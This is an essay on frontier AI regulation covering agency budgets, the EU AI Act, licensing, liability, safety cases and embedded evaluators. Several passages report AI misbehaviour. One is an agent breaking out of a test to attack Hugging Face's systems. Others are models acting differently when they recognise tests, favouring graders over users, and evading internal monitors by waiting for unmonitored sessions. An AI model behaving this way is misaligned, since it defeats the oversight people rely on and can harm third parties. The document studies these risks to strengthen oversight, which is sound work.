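When the *Science* paper came out in May 2024, its authors compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion, which is 670 times as much. The two budget figures appear in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*.

The comparison is a little unfair. The FDA oversees food, medicines, medical devices and tobacco from many thousands of firms, while an AI regulator would watch only a handful of frontier developers. A better comparison is between the institute's budget and the cost of what it examines. Its $10 million is 1% of the $1 billion that each of the largest training runs will soon cost. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 specialists and leaves nothing for the computing they need to test a model. The complaint about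 the institute's budget is therefore still fair, even if the 670-fold comparison exaggerates the problem.

The American budget has hardly changed since. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032, though authorising money only permits Congress to spend it. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many "critical technical experts" it may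 hire. The FDA's 2024 budget was 67 times larger than even the $100 million Obernolte proposed.

CAISI has also lost its director, Chris Fall, who resigned after three months. Arvind Raman took over as acting head. Bennet (2026) reported the change in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Raman already runs CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards and does not regulate companies. CAISI tests models when developers agree to it.

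Britain has provided more money. The government put £100 million into its effort in 2023, and by 2025 the AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year. That pays for one of the largest groups of government testers anywhere, but they too rely on developers' voluntary cooperation.

The main shortage in Brussels is staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people. The Commission counted over 40 people in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, and more than 140 in the whole AI Office, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. McNeil reported at the end of July that another 38 people would join the office to monitor companies. But Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, still gave about 40 for the safety unit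 in October, so the 38 had either not arrived or had mostly been counted already.

Either number is low. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the unit's present staff. Hiring has also been slow. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found the post still vacant the following year, along with the job of running the safety unit. The AI Office has since appointed an adviser. The people who can test frontier models are also the ones developers most want to hire, and developers can offer them shares.

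Companies could pay for their own supervision. Nearly half of the FDA's money comes from fees on the industries it regulates. If five frontier developers each paid $20 million, about 2% of the cost of one very large training run, CAISI would have the $100 million that Obernolte wanted. An agency might go easy on the firms that fund it, but Congress could reduce that risk by fixing the fee in law, so that a developer owes the same amount whether or not it likes the agency's decisions.

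### A third of research budgets

The additional safety research that experts request would cost far more than any regulator. Bengio and colleagues want companies and public funders each to pay for it from their own AI research budgets, so taxpayers would not cover the companies' share. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author, said in the University of Oxford's release that a third of those budgets "should be the minimum". Governments could also offer prizes, or promise to buy something that does not exist yet, such as a reliable test for deception.

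The paper's only justification for the figure is that it would be comparable to what companies and funders spend on making AI more capable. The two amounts are comparable only if capabilities research also takes about a third, with the rest going to something else, such as turning models into products.

A company that spends $10 billion a year on AI research, $500 million of it on safety, would have to raise safety spending to $3.3 billion and cut everything else by 30% to reach one third without a bigger budget. To avoid those cuts, it would need another $4.25 billion. Developers that can't raise the extra money would have to slow their other research to meet the one-third request.

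The one-third target would also be easy to game, because many kinds of work make a model both safer and more profitable. Training a chatbot to follow instructions reduces accidents and pleases customers. Guarding the weights keeps them from terrorists and competitors. A company could count all of this as safety spending without lying. Computing time is also one of the largest costs, and the company sets its own internal price for it, so it could charge its safety team the full market rate for chips and its product teams only the cost of electricity.

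OpenAI's record shows how a promise of this type can fail. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible for this research in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the pledged amount would have become a smaller share of its total computing power each year. If a company's computing power grows tenfold, 20% of the original amount is 2% of the new total.

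A stricter definition could count only work that the developer would not have done for commercial reasons, but auditors would struggle to judge motives, and the rule would punish companies for finding safety methods that customers like. Starting with disclosure would be more practical. Developers would report chip-hours and staff under fixed headings, auditors would check the totals, and outsiders could argue about which headings should count. The civil society groups that called for a moratorium in September 2026 asked for something similar. None of the frontier laws described below requires a minimum level of safety spending.

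### The laws in force

The four main sets of rules differ most in what officials can demand.

| Law | Who is covered | What officials can demand | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforced since August 2026 | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for models with systemic risk | Documents, access to the model, corrective measures, withdrawal from the market | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
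| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Published safety frameworks and model reports, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks, incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
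| China's interim measures on generative AI, since August 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China | For many services, a security assessment and registration; details of training data and algorithms | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |

The EU's powers are the widest. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph describes how officials are meant to escalate, starting with a request for documents. If those are not enough, or if the Commission's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, officials can evaluate the model themselves or appoint outside experts to do so, and can require access to it, including its source code. They can then order the developer to reduce a risk and, in the worst case, to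 withdraw the model. They can stop to negotiate at several points, and the Commission can make a developer's offer binding.

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 101*, also applies the limit of 3% of turnover to fines for companies that withhold information or refuse access. Christoph instead gives a limit of 1% for these offences. With that lower limit, a company with something to hide would find it cheaper to refuse an inspection than to fail one. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

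Christoph estimates that a fine of 3% of revenue would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would risk a $300 million fine in the EU, but only $1 million, or 0.01% of its revenue, for one violation in California. No developer of that size will change its plans to avoid a $1 million fine. The American laws depend much less on fines than on embarrassment and the chance that a published document will help someone win a lawsuit.

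The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, and asked extra questions of developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Christoph had recommended in May that the office begin with routine questions to everyone instead of waiting for a scandal. Fines will probably take much longer. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the closest precedent. The Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of that law taking effect, and fined it €120 million two years later. Frontier developers may release several generations of models in that time. McNeil notes that earlier fines on American technology companies have annoyed Trump, so the Commission also has to consider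 Washington's reaction.

Amendments in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not delay these powers, but they reportedly postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, in areas such as recruitment and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. They also gave the AI Office sole charge of some products that developers build on their own models, so the same small staff has more to do. National regulators are not ready to help much. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement.

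A more serious gap is that the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Hugging Face break-in therefore fell into what Uuk, summarising a New York Times report, calls a murky area for enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. More staff would not close this gap if the law prevents them from overseeing tests before release.

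California comes closer on that point because large developers must send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. But neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets up a body with the right to test a model before release. The RAISE Act does create an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which has experience supervising companies with more money than it has.

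Of the four, China's rules are the closest to a licence. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the service, and officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Much of the assessment concerns whether the model produces content the state forbids, which is a different concern from the one in the *Science* paper. The 2023 measures also exempt research and internal use, so they would not have covered an accident like the one at Hugging Face either.

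In the United States, Congress may override the state laws. Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal a statute. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had since drafted a federal framework that would pre-empt many state laws, make CAISI permanent and add safety rules for frontier models. One good federal law would be better than several state ones, since training a model in another state does not make it safer. But Congress could pass the pre-emption and weaken the rest, which would leave the country with a testing centre on $10 million or $20 million a year and no one with the power to demand documents.

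### The American restrictions of 2026

In June 2026, the US government used export controls, the rules that keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to force Anthropic to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did not need any of these laws to do so. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities. OpenAI had to delay the full launch and release the model in restricted tiers (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

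In June 2026, a government with hardly any AI law took a leading model off the market, reviewed it and let it back within weeks, and the companies obeyed. This was the speed that Bengio and colleagues had asked for. The episode is evidence that governments are not powerless against frontier developers.

It was poor regulation, though. Nolan describes the government as acting "with few rules or transparency". It had not published a threshold in advance, so OpenAI couldn't reliably know whether its next model would pass. Export rules were also a poor fit, because they govern who receives a technology, and a chatbot company can't easily tell a foreigner from a citizen. That is probably why a restriction aimed at foreigners led Anthropic to suspend the models for everybody. In the EU, a developer would have had the right to see the Commission's preliminary findings before being fined, and to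 appeal to a court.

The July break-in at Hugging Face then exposed a worse problem with the policy. Two models were behind it: GPT-5.6 Sol, which had recently had its restricted launch, and a more capable model that OpenAI had never planned to release. Officials had closely scrutinized which customers could use GPT-5.6, but controls on customers could not stop an accident in OpenAI's own tests. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the tests.

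### Licensing and its critics

A licensing authority would do openly and under published rules what American officials did case by case. Developers would need its permission before training or releasing a model above a certain level of capability. It could attach conditions to a licence, such as security good enough to resist foreign hackers, or withdraw the licence. Bengio and colleagues would reserve licensing for "exceptionally capable future AI systems".

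The usual objection is capture, meaning that the regulated companies end up steering the regulator. When Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, critics immediately suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because only a few companies understand frontier models well. They would supply much of the agency's advice and many of its staff, and they would prefer conditions they already meet. But a weak regulator is easier to capture than a strong one. An office with 40 people has to rely on the companies' explanations, whereas one with its own engineers and computing can check them. The risk of capture is therefore also a reason for the budgets that Congress has declined to provide. A bigger budget wouldn't remove that risk, so a licensing law should at least ban officials from moving straight to a company they have licensed.

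Critics also say licensing is too slow. The FDA's target for a standard review of a new drug is ten months, by which time a frontier model may be out of date. But if auditors are present from the start of development, as Bengio and colleagues propose, most of the review can happen while the model is still training. The American review of Anthropic's models took weeks, which suggests a quick decision is possible, though nobody outside the government can say how thorough it was.

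The *Science* paper would exempt smaller models, which weakens the objection that regulation would harm small developers. Those developers would stay exempt only if the licensing threshold rose as chips became cheaper. Stuart Russell, another co-author of the paper, said in the University of Oxford's release that there were "more regulations on sandwich shops" than on AI companies. A firm that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford to comply.

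Developers who publish their models' weights have a better case. A licence that required a developer to be able to withdraw its model would in effect forbid publishing the weights. Supporters of open models think this would hand the field to a few closed companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear the same. Frank Hutter, a co-author from the University of Freiburg, wants to keep research on "less capable open-source AI systems" easy to enter, which concedes that the most capable ones may be restricted. It seems right to refuse permission to publish the weights of a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, but not those of a model that merely scores well on mathematics tests. A licensing authority would need the technical skill to tell these cases apart.

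### Liability and the November lawsuits

The alternative is to let companies build what they like and make them pay for the damage. This approach uses existing courts, doesn't require anyone to forecast which models will be dangerous, and gives the developer, who knows most about the model, a reason to use that knowledge. Bengio and colleagues want developers to be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including harms that foreseeably follow from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour they can't predict. A company then couldn't defend itself by saying it had no idea what the system would do, and saying so might even count against it.

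Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion in expected damage. Compulsory insurance would help up to a point. American nuclear operators contribute to a shared fund when one of them has a serious accident. A similar fund for AI would give developers a reason to watch each other, but it could not pay for the damage from a pandemic.

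European law covers this only in part. For products sold from 9 December 2026, new product liability rules count software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation. Only individuals can use these rules, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need another legal basis for a claim. Uuk reports that Voss considers AI liability neglected and that other members of the European Parliament have proposed adding it to the AI Act.

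Two American lawsuits in November 2026 will show how far older laws apply to AI. On the 16th, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Each side has an argument about whether the break-in was foreseeable. Stan called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test environment to attack another company's live systems, so OpenAI can argue that it had no precedent. But OpenAI's own safety framework had long treated hacking as a dangerous ability, and the agents were taking a hacking test at the time, so the company should probably have expected them to try it.

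If California wins, developers will have a strong reason to isolate their tests properly, which none of the statutes has given them. They may also become more careful about what they write down, because a frank internal memo about a risk, though good safety practice, is evidence after an accident that the company knew. Lawmakers could reduce this caution by giving some legal protection to developers who report a hazard promptly and act on it.

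The other suit, filed in San Francisco on 12 November, asks for much more. Non-profits including Public Citizen want to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. Legislators wrote those laws to protect customers from being cheated and competitors from being undercut, so the claim seems unlikely to succeed. The plaintiffs are also asking a judge to make the decision that Bengio and colleagues would give to a licensing authority. The court has no engineers on its staff and no right to inspect a model beyond what the two sides' lawyers can obtain.

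## Requiring proof of safety and independent tests

The non-profits suing in San Francisco have to convince a judge that frontier AI is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues want to reverse the burden of proof, so that a developer would have to show that a powerful system is safe before going ahead, instead of the government having to show that it is dangerous.

Drug companies already have to show a regulator that a drug is safe before it can be approved. Britain applied the same rule to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators now have to make a written case that each installation is safe, and a regulator has to accept it before the installation can operate.

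Who bears the burden of proof matters mainly when nobody knows whether a model is safe, which is the normal situation with a new frontier model. The developer can release such a model if the state must prove danger, but not if the developer must first prove safety. Applied strictly, a requirement to prove safety could stop frontier development altogether, so its effect depends largely on how much proof a government demands and what it accepts as proof.

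### What a clean test result proves

Tests of a model's abilities are limited as proof of safety because they show only the least it can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. It will probably do about as well on other questions from that set. But real attackers don't take their tasks from the set, and they may get much more out of the model with better tools or an approach the testers never tried. Safeguards therefore have to account for more ability than the tests revealed, and the tests can't show how much more.

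Tests of how often a model misbehaves have a different limit, which is a matter of arithmetic. If a model fails in a share p of all trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of such a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the "rule of three", a model that completes 300 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. If people used that model a million times a day, it could fail 10,000 times a day.

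Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If each trial is an agent working for an hour, and the developer runs 1,000 agents at once, the tests take about four months. A single failure would raise the number needed to about 4.7 million.

Using trials to estimate how often a model will fail assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials. Some users also search for wording that makes a model misbehave. Random tests might hit that wording once in a million trials, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

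Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that joint research with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it, and it recognises 99.9% of tests. If it completes three million trials without a failure, only 3,000 of them show how it behaves when it thinks it is not being tested, so its failure rate in ordinary use could be as high as one in 1,000. In practice, nobody can make this correction because nobody knows what share of the tests the model recognised.

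Evaluators have some ways around this. They can examine the model's internal workings, read the reasoning it writes before it acts, or study records of real work that it had no reason to think was a test. All of these require much more access than an ordinary customer gets. Apollo Research (2026) argues that tests for loss of control in particular must be hard to game.

### A safety case, step by step

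No single test can prove a frontier model safe, so a developer has to combine several kinds of evidence in an argument, called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Someone other than the developer then has to challenge the case and decide whether it is good enough.

Take a developer whose engineers want to use a new coding agent in 50,000 sessions a week.

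1. **Claim.** The agent will evade its monitoring in fewer than one in 100,000 sessions. The claim covers one version of the model, used only for programming, with no access to the systems that train its successor.
2. **Argument.** For an evasion to happen, the agent has to try it and the monitor has to miss it. If the agent tries in fewer than one in 1,000 sessions, and the monitor misses fewer than one in 100 attempts, multiplying the two gives one in 100,000.
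3. **Evidence.** The agent made no attempt in 3,000 realistic tests. Engineers also staged 300 attempts of their own, and the monitor caught them all. By the rule of three, these results are just enough to support the two figures.
4. **Challenge.** Outside evaluators look for ways the argument could fail. Suppose they discover that 2% of sessions have no monitoring. The monitor then misses about 3% of attempts, and the real rate could be three times what the developer claimed. If the agent can tell which sessions those are and waits for one, it evades monitoring every time it tries, and the rate could be 100 times as high.
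5. **Decision.** A regulator accepts the case, rejects it or attaches conditions. Even if the claim is true, 50,000 sessions a week allow one evasion every two weeks. That may be tolerable if the agent can only spoil some test code, but not if it could copy itself out of the company.

Gaps like the one in step 4 do occur. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks with Redwood Research testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported several ways an agent could evade that system. It also found that, when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and reward. OpenAI has since begun monitoring this stage for its most capable models.

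Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out a real list of claims for the same danger. A developer must be able to state confidently that:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers
- strong tests found no tendency to do so
- the model never attempted it during internal use
- the developer would detect any reasoning about it

The third claim depends on the fourth. A log with no attempts in it is reassuring only if the developer would have noticed one.

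Safety cases have failed in other industries. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the exercise as paperwork. AI developers face the same temptation, with far more money at stake. Challenging the safety case is therefore the step a government should be least willing to leave to the developer.

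### The Safety Assurance Framework

The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 sought ways to enforce the red lines set in Beijing, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Under their framework, models below an early-warning threshold need only light testing, and more capable ones need a safety case.

IDAIS says the case for a system's safety should be a quantitative analysis that "would convince the scientific community" that its design is safe. For very advanced systems, the case should also cover the company, including its staff's incentives and who is accountable for what.

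Under the framework, software would keep checking after release that the assumptions behind the safety case still held, and would shut the model down if someone used it outside its approved scope. The coding agent above, for instance, would stop if an engineer connected it to the company's training systems. Governments would collect reports on where critical services had come to rely on AI. They could also give AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public, like the one doctors have. Each country could write its own version of the framework, provided countries recognised one another's.

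The demand for numerical risk estimates is the hardest part to meet. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed that same autumn doubted that reliable methods for estimating AI risks existed. The design also has a gap, because tests decide which models need a safety case, and the Venice scientists themselves wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. A model that concealed its abilities would stay below the threshold and face only the lighter requirements.

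In Shanghai in July 2025, the group focused mainly on deception. IDAIS reported that the participants wanted international cooperation to keep advanced systems controllable and in line with human intentions. They also asked for research into systems that are safe by design. Such systems would help with the Venice gap, because a guarantee built into the design would not depend on the model behaving honestly in a test. Nobody has yet shown how to build a frontier model that way. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* described the Shanghai text as the first global call to keep AI under human control, but the group's own Ditchley statement came two years earlier.

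### When the tests should happen

The expert requests cover the whole life of a model.

| Stage | What to examine | What can go wrong if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts of the model's abilities, and the site's security | The developer builds something it cannot contain |
| During training | Intermediate versions, and what the training rewards | The model learns bad behaviour and then how to hide it |
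| Before internal use | Permissions, monitoring and the agent's behaviour | Staff give an unreliable agent access to sensitive systems |
| Before release | Possible misuse, and the strength of safeguards | The public discovers the problem |
| After release | New uses, new tools and incidents | The safety case goes out of date |

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly worked at the fourth stage, receiving a nearly finished model shortly before the public did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this was not enough. Some of the worst accidents could happen inside the company long before release, for example if a model sabotaged the training of its successor. Much of the danger depends on the company's procedures, which an evaluator cannot examine by questioning a model. The model may also recognise that it is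 being tested.

The Hugging Face break-in is a strong example of the first problem. It began during OpenAI's own tests, so even a perfect examination before release would have come too late. The model that OpenAI never planned to release might never have been examined at all.

Apollo Research gives another reason to test models during training. It argues that a model with hidden goals can escape detection only if it conceals its actions well and its reasoning is unreadable. An earlier version may have the goals but conceal its actions poorly or reason readably, so evaluators could catch it then. This depends on the order in which the three traits develop, which nobody knows. Apollo accepts that a model might be undetectable throughout training, in which case earlier tests would not help. But its joint research with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over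 what a user asked for as reinforcement learning continues. Evaluators can't observe this change if they see only the finished model.

OpenAI now accepts much of this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months after it disclosed the break-in, states that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any frontier reinforcement learning run. However, the paper describes safety cases as only an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists separate protections for research, internal use and release. But the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's formal account of how it complies with European and Californian law, covers internal use only "in some cases", namely where a model might get round the people overseeing it. OpenAI can therefore change most of its protections for internal use without revising the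 document it shows to regulators.

### The case for outside evaluators

Experts already favoured outside audits in 2024. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether 27 safeguards would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination.

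| Safeguard | Experts who agreed it would help, from lowest to highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside review of the developer's own testing methods | 63–83% |
| Outside audits of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Outside limits that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

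At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. But the survey assumed that the law required every measure, that companies carried them out well and that competent regulators oversaw them. The results are therefore weak evidence about the voluntary, restricted-access audits that developers were offering. Only six of the 76 experts worked in industry.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often had limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) argued for rigorous third-party audits of the leading companies. By September, after the July break-in, the heads of several developers had promised to take in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman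 said on 12 September that OpenAI's would have "employee-like access".

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to make that promise more specific in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, so support for independent checks on developers is evidently not limited to people who believe AI threatens humanity.

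The signatories want evaluators in every frontier company, examining real incidents and working practices as well as models. The pilot programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November can be compared directly with the signatories' five conditions.

| Condition in the letter | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|
| Independence: no company ownership or control, no other significant business with the company, no pay that depends on the findings | Four outside organisations, one of which works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
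| Several evaluators with different expertise | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own subject |
| Openness about methods and findings, with only temporary and limited redactions | Apollo will publish two reports, but needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to use what staff tell it |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Short assignments: six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
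| Access equal to that of highly privileged staff | Selected models, data and systems, pre-approved employees, no internal messages |

OpenAI meets the second condition but falls well short of the fifth. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff matter because they tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing. An employee who has noticed a problem is unlikely to tell assessors about it if the company is involved.

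The publication terms are better than they first look. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know where to be suspicious. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and fairly concludes that the programme is welcome but does not fulfil Altman's promise.

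The four assignments also differ greatly. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may be useful engineering, but it is not the independent check that the letter describes.

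OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. The first point is not quite right, because the Centre for the Governance of AI had published detailed recommendations in September. Its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising the alarm. Assessors who visit for six weeks cannot follow a model from the start of its training to its use by staff.

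Like OpenAI, Anthropic has faced doubts about its approach. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether it would create meaningful oversight.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the evaluators are independent. The same names recur on the boards of the forum's twelve member organisations, and many of these organisations belong to a network that grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes AI risk very seriously. One signatory, Page Hedley of Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The letter's conditions would require evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, but would not bar former company staff or evaluators who share donors.

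Evaluators' ties to donors and developers could bias their results in either direction. Donors who fear AI may prefer evaluators who find danger, while evaluators who hope to work for a developer have a reason to judge it leniently. Charging every developer a fee, which a regulator would collect and use to pay evaluators, would reduce both problems.

None of the letter's five conditions gives evaluators the power to stop anything. Evaluators could report directly to the company's board, but the board could ignore them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. The outside auditors promised under the White House Accord will face the same problem.

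### European rules and British access

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to shifting the burden of proof to developers. Developers that sign it must send the AI Office a report, effectively a safety case, explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already examined or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

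The Code is weaker than what the Venice scientists wanted in two ways. First, a developer does not need the AI Office's approval before it releases a model, so officials who find its argument unconvincing can act only after the release. Second, the Code entitles evaluators to "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues note, does not define the term. A developer could in good faith offer a week of typed questions when an evaluator thought a month with the model's internals was appropriate. The AI Office could settle this by publishing the minimum access required for each kind of test.

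Britain's AI Security Institute depends even more on goodwill. In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to stop giving the institute new models before release. It argued that the United States should check American companies' systems first, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The companies did not object, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, so the first refusal may have come before the White House asked.

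The US administration lifted its block on Britain's testing of AI models on 11 October, Reuters reported. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presents the reversal as a softer American line on international safety work. The reversal allows companies to share their models again, but they can still refuse.

The US government's stated reason was weak, because two governments can test the same model at once and the British institute has much more money than its American counterpart. The dispute left the British institute unable to count on early access to new American models for about two weeks, even though nobody had broken a law. A British law requiring pre-release tests of any model sold in Britain would make that access more reliable, but developers could respond by delaying their British releases.

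### What developers object to

Developers' most serious worry is security. Each additional person with access to a frontier model gives spies someone else to bribe or hack, and a thief who copied the weights could use the model without any safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) set out technical protections to reduce this risk when evaluators work remotely. Embedding evaluators at the company reduces it further, because they use the company's machines and nothing needs to leave the building. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment. Developers already trust thousands of employees, so they can't easily argue that six vetted visitors are an intolerable risk.

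Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator who has seen a new training method cannot forget it. OpenAI's terms include cooling-off periods, and the signatories of the September letter would allow temporary redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety. Some secrecy also serves the public, since a full report on how to evade a company's monitoring would help attackers, and perhaps future models trained on it. But a company could also use redactions to hide an embarrassing result, so someone else should settle disputes over them.

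Critics can fairly complain about delay when tests begin only after a model is finished, but the complaint is weaker when evaluators have followed the training. The experts intend the remaining delay, which occurs when a safety case fails.

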